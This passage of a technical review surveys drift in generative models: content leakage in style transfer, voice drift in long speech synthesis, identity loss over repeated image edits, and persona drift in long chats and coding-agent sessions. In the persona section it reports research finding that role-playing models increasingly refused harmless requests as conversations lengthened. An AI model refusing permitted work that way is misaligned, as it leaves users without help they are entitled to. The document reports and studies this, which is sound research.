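A fixed α of 0.5 removed nearly as much leakage as the adaptive search, so the search mainly helps with style. The fixed value weakened even references that weren't leaking, and made the set of pictures less consistent. In a user study, people preferred Only-Style to StyleAligned by 357 votes to 137. Only-Style's main experiments used prompts that named one simple subject and one style. For more complicated prompts, someone would first have to identify which words refer to the subject.

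### Taking content out of the reference's vector

Systems like IP-Adapter compress the reference into a vector before the image model receives it, so there are no patches to weaken. Researchers have to remove the content from the vector itself. InstantStyle, from 2024, does this by subtracting CLIP's vector for the name of the reference's subject from CLIP's vector for the reference.

Zhu and colleagues object that CLIP's vectors for pictures and text don't line up well enough for subtraction, which therefore also damages the style. They use the text only to decide which elements of the picture's vector to set to zero. The similarity between the two vectors is the sum of the products of their elements, so the elements with the largest products contribute most to the picture's match with its subject. If the picture's vector were (0.9, 0.1, −0.5, 0.7) and the text's were (0.8, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1),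 the products would be 0.72, 0.03, −0.10 and 0.07. The method sorts the products into two groups and sets the elements in the higher group to zero, here only the first. With some portraits, setting between one and five elements to zero was enough to keep the reference image's face out of the generated picture.

Zhu and colleagues tested masking on references that combined 10 kinds of object with various styles. Its leakage score was 0.478, against 0.596 for InstantStyle, and it matched the text prompt in 97.2% of cases, against 82.0%. InstantStyle had a slightly higher style score, at 0.290 against 0.273, but this score is the similarity to the reference minus the leakage score. Without that subtraction, masking has the lowest similarity of the seven methods compared, at 0.751, and StyleAligned has the highest, at 0.964. The ranking therefore depends heavily on how much of the similarity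 one counts as style. Human raters, who could decide that for themselves, preferred masking most often, in 36.7% of cases, against 24.3% for the next best method.

### How much style the removal costs

The clearest measurement of the trade-off comes from Le, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, who varied the amount of content they removed and kept the rest of their system the same. Their task was slightly different, since the user supplied one picture for the content and another for the style. From a collection of pictures with known contents and styles, they worked out which directions in CLIP's vectors correspond to content. They then removed that part from the style picture's vector *z*:

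*z*(clean) = *z* − α*P*(*z*)

Here *P*(*z*) is the part of *z* that lies along the content directions, and α sets how much of it to remove. They also removed style from the content picture's vector.

| Strength of removal | Style | Leakage | Similarity to the content picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.0 | 34.1 | 51.6 |
| 0.6 | 34.9 | 21.6 | 65.5 |
| 1 | 26.8 | 17.6 | 69.3 |

Full removal roughly halved both leakage and style. The middle setting, which the researchers chose for their system, achieved 76% of the possible reduction in leakage but lost 69% as much style as full removal. No setting removed most of the leakage while keeping most of the style.

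Some trade-off between strong style and low leakage may be unavoidable. Le and colleagues found that their method still struggled with styles that depend on shape, where the style could alter the object's outline or pose. If a style draws people with huge heads and tiny bodies, removing everything about people would also remove much of the style. But a method can have both more leakage and a weaker style than another. In the same comparison, an older method called DiffuseIT had a leakage score of 38.2 and a style score of only 26.5, both worse than TRACE's.

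Zhou and Chen (2026), in *CLeaR*, report that they could improve both at once. They generate a picture from a written description of the reference's content, compute its features *c*, and remove that direction from the reference's features *f*:

*f*(style) = *f* − [(*f* · *c*) / ‖*c*‖²] × *c*

For example, if *f* is (3, 4) and *c* is (2, 0), the result is (0, 4), which has no component in the direction of the content. The system does this in five vision networks, because each represents style and content differently. It then adjusts a random picture until its features match the cleaned features in all five. The finished picture looks like a sheet of brushstrokes or texture with no clear objects, and it replaces the original as the reference for an IP-Adapter. During the last tenth of the denoising steps, the system also nudges the image being generated towards the cleaned features.

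The comparison covered 73 styles and eight other methods, including these five. A higher score is better in both columns, and the leakage ratings come from a language model:

| Method | Style similarity | Freedom from leakage (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Distillation | 0.630 | 1.84 |
| StyleShot | 0.505 | 3.72 |
| InstantStyle | 0.492 | 2.75 |
| Masking (Zhu and colleagues) | 0.416 | 3.45 |
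| StyleAligned | 0.206 | 3.85 |
| CLeaR | 0.682 | 4.16 |

Among the older methods, Attention Distillation transferred the most style but also the most content, and masking again leaked less content than InstantStyle but transferred somewhat less style. CLeaR scored best on both style and content leakage, although four of the other eight methods scored higher for aesthetic quality. It also had an advantage on style, because the network that scored style was one of the five it had optimised for. Zhou and Chen say that networks and judges not involved in the optimisation showed the same trends. The figures are for the complete system, so they don't show how much removing the content direction achieves by itself.

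StyleAligned's result shows that such rankings can change from test to test. It leaked more than any other method in the tests by Aravanis and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues, but here it leaked less than all the other older methods and transferred very little style. Zhou and Chen suggest that StyleAligned can depend on having the style's name in the prompt, which their test left out and Only-Style's test included.

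CLeaR also lets the user decide what counts as content. One reference was a painting of a starry night with a large tree and a church steeple. When the written description mentioned both, the cleaned picture kept only the starry brushstrokes. When Zhou and Chen deleted "tree" from the description, the tree came back but the steeple did not. Deleting "church steeple" instead brought back only the steeple.

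## How voices and subjects drift in long recordings and repeated edits

A speech model that reads a chapter aloud in a cloned voice may sound less like the speaker at the end than at the start. Similarly, when a user edits a portrait many times, each picture can look much like the one before, yet the last may show a different person. In both cases, the model partly imitates its own earlier output, so it can copy its small errors and add new ones. *Stable Autoregressive Speech Generation with Low-Frame-Rate High-Dimensional Continuous Tokens* (Luo, Gu and Yao, 2026) describes how the timbre, loudness or speaking rate of generated speech can change gradually until the sound collapses.

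In ordinary training, a speech model learns to continue real recordings and an image editor learns to change clean pictures, so both get little practice working from their own mistakes before people use them.

Voice-cloning systems usually keep the reference recording in the input throughout speech generation. Image editors often receive only the latest version, so after the first edit they can no longer copy from the original picture.

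### How small errors add up

Suppose that every step adds an error of 1 in the same direction, and let *e*ₙ be the distance from the original after *n* steps. A model that only copies its latest output follows the rule

*e*ₙ₊₁ = *e*ₙ + 1

If a fixed reference also pulls each step back by a fraction *k* of the distance, the rule becomes

*e*ₙ₊₁ = (1 − *k*) × *e*ₙ + 1

A model can also exaggerate what it copies, for example by multiplying the old distance by 1.1 before it adds the new error. Starting from zero, the distances are:

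| Steps | Copying only | With a fixed reference (*k* = 0.2) | With exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 4.5 | 15.9 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 4.9 | 57.3 |

With the reference, the distance levels off at 1/*k*, which is 5 here, because the pull there cancels each new error. A reference therefore limits drift but does not prevent it. A weaker pull allows more drift, and with *k* = 0.05 the distance could reach 20. Real errors vary in direction and partly cancel out, so a real system would not follow these numbers.

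### Measuring a voice window by window

Researchers measure speaker drift by cutting the output into short windows and comparing each window's speaker embedding with that of the reference recording. Lim, Woo and Kim (2026), in *Speaking Longer Than Learned*, did this for VoXtream2, a model that starts speaking before it has received the whole text. They used roughly the first eight seconds of each of 281 English recordings, which were up to four minutes long, as the reference and had the model read the rest of the transcript.

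From the first ten-second segment to the fifth, similarity to the reference fell from 0.760 to 0.695 and the share of wrong words rose from 2.7% to 11.2%, but the two changes had different causes.

VoXtream2's developers trained it on 50-second clips of 625 frames, so the highest frame positions occurred only near the end of a clip, when little text was left. In longer readings, the model skipped words and moved through the text at almost twice its normal rate as it approached position 625. By default, it clears part of its memory at that point, which could have been the cause, so Lim and colleagues postponed the clearing to position 900. The model still sped up near 625, where word errors jumped from 7.3% to 49.8%. Errors hardly changed when it cleared that memory at 900.

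The loss of likeness was more gradual. When VoXtream2 clears its memory, it keeps the reference recording and the most recent half of its window, about 25 seconds of its own speech. To test whether the model still needed the reference, the researchers blocked attention to it after 30 seconds. Similarity fell from 0.73 to 0.23 in the next window, although the model could still attend to at least 16 seconds of its own speech in the same voice. Its own speech was evidently a poor substitute for the recording. However, some of the drop may have another cause, since earlier work on language models found that keeping the first few tokens helps a model with limited memory stay stable.

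The researchers then made two changes without retraining the model. They shortened the window to 375 frames, which kept the model away from the problem positions and left less of its own speech to compete with the reference. They also added 1.5 to the match score of every reference frame, which multiplied its weight by about 4.5 relative to the other frames. The shorter window alone raised average similarity from 0.659 to 0.683, and adding the stronger attention raised it to 0.759. Word errors fell from 8.6% to 4.8% and then to 3.6%.

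Similarity also falls in real speech, so a drift score needs a human baseline. These are Lim and colleagues' results for the first 30 seconds and for the half-minute that starts three minutes in:

| Speech | First 30 seconds | After three minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 0.849 | 0.826 | −0.023 |
| Real recordings passed through VoXtream2's codec | 0.771 | 0.748 | −0.023 |
| VoXtream2 | 0.734 | 0.595 | −0.139 |
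| VoXtream2 with both changes | 0.770 | 0.754 | −0.016 |
| MOSS-TTS-v1.5 | 0.757 | 0.679 | −0.078 |
| Qwen3-TTS | 0.780 | 0.560 | −0.220 |

With both changes, VoXtream2 drifted no more than the real speakers did, and its likeness was about as good as its codec allows. But the researchers chose the two settings on the same recordings they used for the final scores, so the benefit may be somewhat smaller on new material. Listeners rated the naturalness and sound quality of the original and changed versions equally, at 4.03 out of 5, but they did not rate likeness.

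Other researchers compare neighbouring parts of the output instead, which requires no reference recording. In *A Novel Automatic Framework for Speaker Drift Detection in Synthesized Speech*, Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026) cut each clip into three parts and had language models judge from the parts' similarity scores whether the speaker had changed. The best setup scored about 91% on F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. But the researchers made the drifting clips by joining or blending different people's voices. Slow drift within one synthetic voice could be harder to detect this way, because each part would still closely resemble the next.

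### Up to an hour of speech

MOSS-TTS can speak for about an hour in one run. *MOSS-TTS Technical Report* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of giving the model a reference recording. Clone mode puts the recording in the user's request, and the model starts its reply from nothing. Continuation mode puts the recording at the start of the model's own speech and the recording's transcript before the text to read, much as VALL-E does.

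The developers tested both modes on ten texts in each of six length groups, in Chinese and in English. They averaged the similarity of three-second windows. The error rates count characters in Chinese and words in English:

| Texts | Similarity, Clone | Similarity, Continuation | Errors, Clone | Errors, Continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, shortest | 0.693 | 0.699 | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Chinese, longest | 0.601 | 0.630 | 3.4% | 1.9% |
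| English, shortest | 0.646 | 0.635 | 4.6% | 6.6% |
| English, second longest | 0.548 | 0.533 | 4.6% | 6.5% |
| English, longest | 0.444 | 0.512 | 17.5% | 29.5% |

Gong and colleagues conclude that Continuation keeps the voice much steadier than Clone does. The Chinese results support this, with Continuation showing higher similarity and fewer errors in all six groups. In the longest Chinese readings, Continuation performed nearly as well as on shorter texts for more than 30 minutes, while Clone collapsed towards the end.

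The English results are mixed. Clone had the higher average similarity in four of the six groups and fewer errors in five. Continuation preserved the voice better in the longest readings, but it got almost 30% of the words wrong. In the second-longest group, Continuation's average similarity was slightly lower than Clone's, although the developers write that it clearly improved the similarity curves there. With only ten texts in each group, small differences like this one could be due to chance.

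The model drifted even though an hour of speech fits within its context. At 12.5 frames a second, an hour takes 45,000 steps, and the final stage of training used sequences of up to 64,000, with extra long recordings. The reference was available throughout in both modes, so its position in the input may matter as well as its presence. Continuation may work better in Chinese because the real recording and the synthetic speech form one stream, but the developers did not test this explanation.

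### When guidance makes drift worse

Guidance exaggerates the effect of an input by amplifying the difference between the model's predictions with and without it. Luo and colleagues, at ByteDance, built a speech model that does this separately for the voice and the text:

*v* = *v*₁ + λ(*v*₂ − *v*₁) + μ(*v*₃ − *v*₂)

Here *v*₁ is a prediction from the latest audio token alone, *v*₂ also uses all the earlier speech, including the reference recording, and *v*₃ also uses the text. Setting λ and μ to 1 turns guidance off. Raising λ strengthens the voice, and raising μ makes the model follow the text more closely.

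The researchers split 50 seconds of Chinese speech into five ten-second segments and measured similarity in each. With λ at 2.5 and μ at 2, similarity fell from 0.758 in the first segment to 0.578 in the last. A milder setting, with λ rising gradually to 2 as the model refined each token, started slightly lower, at 0.740, but fell only to 0.672, which made it the better choice for a reading of that length.

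The timing of the guidance strongly affected both similarity and word accuracy. With λ at 2.5 and μ at 1.5, applying the full λ from the start of each token's refinement gave a final similarity of 0.402 and a word error rate of 31%. Phasing it in raised the similarity to 0.679 and lowered the error rate to 5%. Luo and colleagues suggest that *v*₁ is unreliable early in the refinement because a single earlier token gives little information about what should come next. Exaggerating the difference from a bad estimate produces a larger error, which the model then copies into the next token, as in the last column of the illustration.

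An average over the whole recording can hide this drift. Two of their settings had almost the same overall similarity, 0.735 and 0.736, but ended at 0.606 and 0.671. Short tests also miss it, because clips in the standard benchmark they used last about four to five seconds, and visible drift in their examples often began only after six seconds.

### Ten edits to one picture

Most benchmarks for repeated editing stop after three to five edits. *ACEdit* (Dorfman, Goren and colleagues, 2026) introduces EdiVal-10, a benchmark of 252 real photographs, each with ten successive instructions, such as to add an object or change its colour. Every sequence includes one or two objects that no instruction mentions, so the researchers can check whether these change.

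The researchers used Gemma 4, a model from Google, to score the final picture from 1 to 5 on three points: its quality, how well it preserved everything that should have stayed the same, and how well it followed the instructions. They compared versions of FLUX.2 klein, a smaller member of the FLUX.2 family, with ACEdit, their own further-trained version:

| Editor | Quality | Preservation | Instructions |
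|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 klein | 2.73 | 3.03 | 3.31 |
| FLUX.2 klein, restoring pixels that barely changed | 2.90 | 3.32 | 3.29 |
| ACEdit | 3.19 | 3.85 | 3.38 |
| ACEdit, trained on five edits instead of ten | 3.23 | 3.29 | 3.25 |
| ACEdit, with the original photograph also in its input | 3.46 | 4.08 | 2.80 |
| FLUX.2 klein base | 1.42 | 1.08 | 3.10 |
| FLUX.2 klein base with MT-OPSD training | 1.95 | 1.29 | 3.16 |

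ACEdit preserved the pictures best among the methods that did not also receive the original. Measurements made without the judge supported this result. Objects that no instruction mentioned differed from their original appearance by a distance of 0.203 with ACEdit, compared with 0.314 with ordinary FLUX.2 klein. Restoring pixels did about as well on these objects, at 0.196, but left visible patches elsewhere.

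The last two rows are less comparable with the rest because those editors worked at half the resolution and the researchers enlarged the resulting pictures afterwards. The team that built ACEdit also created the benchmark, which includes no commercial editors, so it can't show which of today's popular systems best withstand repeated edits. It measures scenes and objects, but not whether a face still looks like the same person.

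Dorfman and colleagues found that picture quality can hold up over long sequences of edits when each edit replaces the subject and background. They suggest that the editing model then draws new content instead of recopying old details. This fits the idea that errors build up through copying.

### A benchmark for faces

For faces, the most relevant figures come from *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (Ren, Zhang and Xia, 2026). Its benchmark favours Phota, a system made by the authors' employer, Phota Labs. Phota builds a reusable profile of a person from a set of photographs and combines it with another company's image model.

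The researchers averaged the face embeddings of each person's photographs and compared every edited picture with that average. These are the similarities at the start of the sequence and after four edits:

| System | Start | After four edits | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| GPT-Image-2 with Phota | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Nano Banana 2 with Phota | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.10 |

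Phota reduced the fall by half with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and by a third with Google's Nano Banana 2. About half of its final advantage over GPT-Image-2, and more than half of its advantage over Nano Banana 2, was there at the start.

The comparison was uneven, however, because the ordinary models received only the picture being edited, while Phota also had a profile built from the person's other photographs. The score used those same photographs as its standard. A fairer test would give GPT-Image-2 several of them with every instruction. In a separate study, people who knew the subjects preferred Phota's pictures in about 1,000 comparisons across all methods. That is better evidence of likeness than a face-recognition score, but the study involved only ten subjects and did not assess repeated edits separately.

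### What each remedy does

Referring back to the original works well when nothing about it should change. VoXtream2 needed to attend more to a recording already in its input. But in editing, the original also contains everything the user has asked to change. When ACEdit received the original photograph with each new instruction, its preservation score rose from 3.85 to 4.08, but its score for following instructions fell from 3.38 to 2.80. In one example, a stool the model had painted yellow turned blue again three edits later.

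ACEdit's main remedy uses the original during training instead. The model makes ten edits in a row, each on its own previous output, so it learns from pictures that already contain its errors. A second editor, the teacher, receives the clean original and all the instructions so far, and its predictions show the model how to correct the result. When the teacher also received the model's previous output, the preservation score fell to 2.81, below the 3.03 of ordinary FLUX.2 klein, probably because the teacher learned to preserve whatever it received, including errors.

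The length of training sequences matters too. Training on five edits achieved only about a third of the improvement in preservation after ten. But length alone is not enough, since MOSS-TTS and Qwen3-TTS both drifted despite training on long recordings of real speech. ACEdit instead trained on its own mistakes. Luo and colleagues approximated this with less compute by adding a little noise to the earlier speech during training, but they did not test how much the noise contributes to stability.

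Feeding a fixed speaker embedding into every step should in principle reduce voice drift, because an embedding that goes straight to the component that generates the sound does not have to compete for attention with a growing amount of synthetic speech. In 21Codec, this kept the voice steady from chunk to chunk, but the comparison was with a decoder that had no speaker vector, not one that used reference tokens. Huang and colleagues state that drift can occur even with a fixed embedding, though their experiments with spliced clips do not test this.

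A Turkish comparison comes closer but is also inconclusive. In *A Comprehensive Objective Evaluation of Modern Text-to-Speech for Turkish*, Ozkose, Kahraman and Haznedaroglu (2026) tracked voice similarity across two-second pieces of longer sentences. CosyVoice, which uses a speaker embedding, was among the steadiest systems, but it had also been fine-tuned on data that included 20 hours of the target speaker, so its weights may have kept the voice steady. VoxCPM2 used a nine-second recording without fine-tuning, and its similarity changed by only 0.0003 from the first piece to the last.

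So there is no good evidence yet that a fixed embedding holds an identity better than reference tokens do. Phota's results do not settle the question for faces either, because the competing models did not have the extra photographs. A direct test would use one model that accepts both embeddings and reference tokens, give it the same recording or photographs in each form, and measure likeness over the same long output.

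## How personas shift in long conversations and coding sessions

A language model can lose its persona over a long conversation in two ways. A persona assigned at the start can fade, so a model playing a pirate gradually comes to sound like an ordinary chatbot. The model can also drift from its default persona into a manner developed during the conversation. For example, a coding assistant that normally denies having preferences may start to name its favourite programming language.

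Both changes may come from the model's earlier replies, which act as unplanned examples. If so, a reply that sounds like the default assistant would weaken the pirate persona, much as a deliberate counter-example does.

*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found signs of such copying in models that worked through mazes, web searches and other tasks over many rounds. While writing the tenth token of a reply, for example, a model attended strongly to tokens near the tenth position in its earlier replies. As the conversation grew, earlier replies took a larger share of attention, while the user's messages kept about the same share. Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 across eight tasks when it kept the whole history, 68.9 when the researchers regularly deleted all but the latest round, and 68.8 when they also added a summary of the deleted rounds. Removing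 the old replies therefore seems to have helped more than adding the summary, although a shorter input may also be easier to use for other reasons.

### Instructions that lose their hold

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early study of fading instructions. The researchers had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as an instruction to reply in French or to be joyful. They then went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with a test question, and scored the answer with a short program that could, for example, detect French. Across 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B followed its own system prompt less and less as the rounds went on. It also began to follow its partner's system prompt, which it could only have picked up from the partner's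 messages.

Li and colleagues suspected that the model gave the system prompt less attention as a conversation went on. In the attention head they plotted, from a smaller Llama model, the prompt's share of attention stayed nearly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If a model instead spread its attention evenly, a 100-token prompt would get 10% of it after 1,000 tokens and 1% after 10,000.

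An experiment tested whether attention matters by raising the system prompt's share of it from π to π*ᵏ*, with *k* between 0 and 1. With *k* = 0.5, for instance, a share of 10% becomes about 32%. The model then followed its system prompt more closely, but its general knowledge scores fell. More attention to the prompt can therefore strengthen its effect, but this doesn't prove that declining attention caused the original drift. Repeating the system prompt worked better in the later turns.

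### Fictional characters over a hundred rounds

Two chatbots in conversation can influence each other, which makes it hard to tell how much of a persona's shift comes from length alone. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Persistent Personas?* by using fixed lists of 102 user messages. They assigned eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, to seven models from the Gemma, Qwen, Nemotron and Gemini families. In the system prompt, they told each model to stay in character even if asked whether it was an AI.

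One list was an interview about the character's life and opinions. The other consisted of ordinary requests from real users, such as for a shortbread recipe or a travel plan. The researchers cut each finished conversation at ten evenly spaced points, from the very start to the end, and added test questions at each point. They ran the same tests on the models without a persona. These are the changes over the conversation, averaged across models and characters:

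| Behaviour | Interview | Ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Staying true to the character | Declined | Declined more |
| Quality of answers to general instructions | Rose towards the level without a persona | Rose, then fell |
| Following exact rules about the form of an answer | No clear trend | Declined |
| Refusing harmful requests | Increased | Increased |
| Refusing harmless requests | Increased | No increase |

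The characters faded towards the default persona and did not become incoherent. The models' personality scores moved away from the character's and towards those of the model without a persona. The researchers also counted word patterns that distinguished a model with a persona from the same model without one, such as Gaston's boasts or the phrase "As an AI". There were 41% fewer of these patterns in the last round than at the start, even though the longest conversation filled less than three quarters of the model's context window.

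The fading personas made the models less likely to answer harmful requests, which they had initially answered more often than models without a persona. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, at first answered in character when asked about causing someone a painful death, but refused the question after 102 rounds. In interviews, however, the models also became more likely to refuse harmless requests, such as a question about staging a massacre for a television programme.

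The results on refusals are more reliable than those on general instructions. A second model judged both, and a human rater agreed with it on 98% of the refusals checked but on only 58% of the choices between two answers to a general instruction.

The difference between the two kinds of conversation fits the idea that replies serve as examples. An interview fills the input with replies in character, while a series of recipes and travel plans fills it with text that sounds more like the default assistant. But the personas weakened in interviews too, and answers about the character's own history and expertise got worse about equally in both settings. A model's own replies are evidently not enough to preserve an assigned persona.

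Larger models lost less of the character, though even the largest lost some. Newer models still drift out of character. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* by Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played students with ADHD telling a friend about their school day. Judges who saw only the latest four turns rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. The average rating fell from 27.5 near the start to 7.6 by the 28th turn.

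When a second model told the student model which behaviours had faded, the final score was 18.9, so the student could still show the persona in the later turns. Part of the earlier fall could have come from the conversation moving on to subjects that gave the student fewer chances to show symptoms. Leins and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which models described their persona consistently when asked directly but drifted from it in open conversation. A tester who only asks the model who it is could miss the change.

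### When the default persona gives way

A model can also move away from its default persona without anyone asking it to. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate controversial subjects for 20 turns. Two copies of the same model settled into a style typical of that model. When different models debated, they moved towards each other's styles, some more than others. GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced, while Claude Haiku 4.5 changed relatively little and its partners took on its habit of commenting on the debate itself.

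How far a model's persona shifts also depends on the subject of the conversation. *The Assistant Axis* reports that models stayed close to their default persona in coding and writing conversations of up to 15 turns but moved away from it in conversations about therapy or philosophy. But real coding sessions can last far longer than 15 turns, and *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that many models change their manner in such sessions.

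They collected 57 sessions from 29 people who had used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex for their own work. Their main comparison of models used one Claude Code session with 1,242 turns and 9,643 steps, with snapshots taken at 12 points. At each point, they gave a model a copy of the conversation so far, told it to set the coding aside, and asked it a question. They discarded the copy afterward so that the question couldn't affect the rest of the session.

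The main questions were about the model as a programmer, such as which language it liked best or whether it got tired of fixing bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer from 0, for simply stating a preference, to 3, for disclaiming personal preferences.

A long input can affect a model whatever it contains. The researchers therefore asked the same questions after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure, and calculated

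gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

A positive gap means that the real session moved the model away from the assistant's usual manner. Here are some of the results:

| Model | After filler | After the real session | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | 0.65 |
| Mistral Large | 2.20 | 1.70 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 2.95 | 2.57 | 0.38 |
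| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

Of the 23 models, 17 had a gap of at least 0.30. Neither the developer nor whether a model reasons before answering predicted the size of the gap. In September 2026, the researchers tested newer models on a sample of sessions. Their gaps also varied widely, with 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

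The scale measures how closely a model fits one particular idea of how an assistant should talk. Claude Opus 4.1 seems stable because its gap is close to zero, but it already expressed preferences freely after filler. A low score therefore doesn't always mean a model has lost its own default manner.

The models' descriptions of their own identity also changed little. Among six models that shifted, questions such as "Who are you?" produced an average gap of only 0.09, compared with 0.61 for questions about programming and 0.63 for questions about the model's relationship with the user. Simple factual questions, such as what the capital of France is, produced no gap in 21 of 22 models.

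All 23 models received a session in which Claude had written the assistant's side. The models from other companies may therefore have picked up Claude's manner, as Llama picked up its partner's instructions in the 2024 experiment. The study doesn't show how far each would shift over a long session of its own.

### An early shift, not a steady slide

Ding and colleagues tested four Claude models at eight points in the first 1,500 steps of the main session to find out when the shift begins. Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after one step, and Haiku 4.5 reached 0.64 by step 5. Sonnet 4.6 showed almost no gap at steps 1 and 5 but reached 0.68 by step 25. Opus 4.1 never showed a clear shift.

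Across all 57 sessions, the gap for Claude Sonnet 5 was present at the first regular checkpoint, a tenth of the way through, and then shrank slightly. The researchers found no steady growth even when they used the full text of each session. Most tests used only about 30,000 characters, so later snapshots did not contain more text than earlier ones, which could have kept the gap from growing in those tests. The model seems to adopt a manner that suits the work, and further hours of similar work add little.

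### Whether a summary resets the persona

When a session gets too long for the context window, the agent replaces the conversation with a summary, a process called context compaction. *Context Compaction Theory (2026)* describes how OpenAI's Codex sends the whole history to the model with a fixed request to summarise it. Codex then warns the user that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

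Replacing earlier conversation with a summary could in principle restore the default persona, because it removes the replies that the model might imitate, but it could also remove an assigned persona. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly (2026)* cites earlier work in which summaries often dropped constraints set by the user, and points out that in real sessions many of the user's instructions appear only in the conversation. A persona that a user sets up partway through a conversation could presumably be lost in the same way. The wording of the request for a summary may affect what is kept. *Lost in Context Compaction (2026)* compares a general request from Anthropic, which asks for details such as the current state and next steps, with one from the coding agent Pi that has a section for the user's constraints and preferences.

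For the default persona, Ding and colleagues compared snapshots from before and after 169 compactions. The gap fell by an average of 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.074 to a rise of 0.019. They had decided in advance that any average change smaller than 0.08 was negligible, and concluded that compaction neither resets nor amplifies the shift.

This rules out a full reset on average, but not a partial one. The average gap in these sessions was only 0.165, so a fall of 0.074 would have removed more than 40% of it. The researchers could also have missed a brief reset, because in the main session they took the second snapshot about 100 steps after each compaction, and two of the Claude models had initially needed only 5 to 25 steps to shift. A snapshot immediately after the summary would be a better test.

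### How much comes from the session itself

When Ding and colleagues replaced the real session with a shuffled version of it, or with part of an unrelated session, the model's manner changed by about the same amount. Text from real agent work was enough to cause the shift, without one session's particular history. This makes it less likely that the model had gradually developed a character through its experiences with one user.

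The gap was 0.684 when measured against a new conversation with no earlier text, and 0.200 when measured against filler. Much of the difference between a model in a long session and the same model in a new chat may therefore come simply from having a long input, even one made of filler.

The size of the shift also depends on the judge. Five judge models scored the answers from the 57 sessions, and their average gaps for Claude Sonnet 5 ranged from −0.116 to 0.166. The highest figure came from the judge used for the main results. When that judge's scores were combined with a GPT model's, the gap was indistinguishable from zero. The ranking of models was more stable. All the judges found larger shifts in Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 than in Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The open model Qwen3-32B shifted in all 57 sessions, by an average of 0.469 according to a different judge. There is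 therefore good evidence that some models change their manner in coding sessions, but only weak evidence that Claude Sonnet 5, the model with the most data, does so.

### One short corrective exchange

Ding and colleagues largely restored the assistant's manner with an exchange of about 78 tokens. In one user message, they reminded the model that it was an AI without aesthetic preferences, continuity between sessions or opinions about the user. In a second, they asked for a bare command and showed the right form of answer. They wrote the model's replies to both messages themselves. Nearly all the models they measured then scored close to 3, and in Claude Sonnet 4.5 the effect lasted through at least 20 further exchanges.

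They also inserted exchanges of the same shape that had nothing to do with personas, as placebos. These are the average scores of Claude Sonnet 5 in ten sessions:

| Text added to the session | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.54 |
| Placebo about headings for notes | 1.90 |
| Placebo about unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Placebo about numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Corrective exchange | 2.91 |
| Corrective instructions before the session and again before the question | 2.99 |

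The placebos produced between a quarter and nearly half of the improvement, so any short and tidy exchange seems to partly reverse the model's shift. The rest depended on the content of the corrective exchange. But that content nearly gave away the answers, since it included a statement that the model had no aesthetic preferences, and the test then included a question about what kind of code it found most beautiful.

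The exchange did more than undo the shift. It also raised the score of Claude Opus 4.1, which had not shifted, to 2.77, compared with 0.88 after filler. This supports the researchers' view that the exchange acts as a general reset, imposing a cautious manner on the model whether or not it had one before.

In Qwen3-32B, the researchers also tried steering the activations back towards the default assistant's. The activations moved as intended, but the answers' scores did not improve.

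### What the shift costs

Ding and colleagues also looked for practical effects, since a coding assistant that says it likes Python does no obvious harm. In one test without tools, they asked for a single command with no introduction or formatting, as a program that runs the output might require. Four Claude models followed this rule 18 to 53 percentage points less often after real sessions than after filler. Their typical answers were also about 1.5 to 10 times as long, depending on the model and session. Models from other companies mostly kept to the format, though several gave much longer answers.

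These problems did not closely follow the persona scores. Claude Opus 4.1 had no persona gap, but its typical answers were 7 to 10 times as long after a real session, and it broke the format rule more often. The session may affect persona and format separately. If so, a developer can't use one to check for the other.

The session interfered less with stricter requests, and it had no effect when the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for a single word or an exact line of code. In a later test of four other formats, Claude Sonnet 5 complied 82% of the time after a real session, and nearly all its failures were correct answers inside an unwanted code block. The corrective exchange raised compliance to 90%, but a placebo raised it to 89%, so repairing the format did not require a reminder about the persona.

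When models had tools, the session seemed to help them. The researchers stopped the main session at 25 points and compared the details of a model's next tool call with those in the original transcript. Three models matched the original more closely after this session than after an equally long GPT session about a different task. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the advantage was 0.324 when the recent work was the same kind as the next step, but only 0.024 when it was not. Ding and colleagues therefore attribute the benefit to useful information in the session, such as file names and error messages, rather than to the change in persona.

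Even this benefit is uncertain, because the comparison left out cases where a model produced no usable tool call. With those cases counted as failures, the advantage remained statistically significant only for Kimi K2.6. In a small test on four new tasks, the earlier session had no consistent effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

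## Ways to keep or restore an intended persona, voice or likeness

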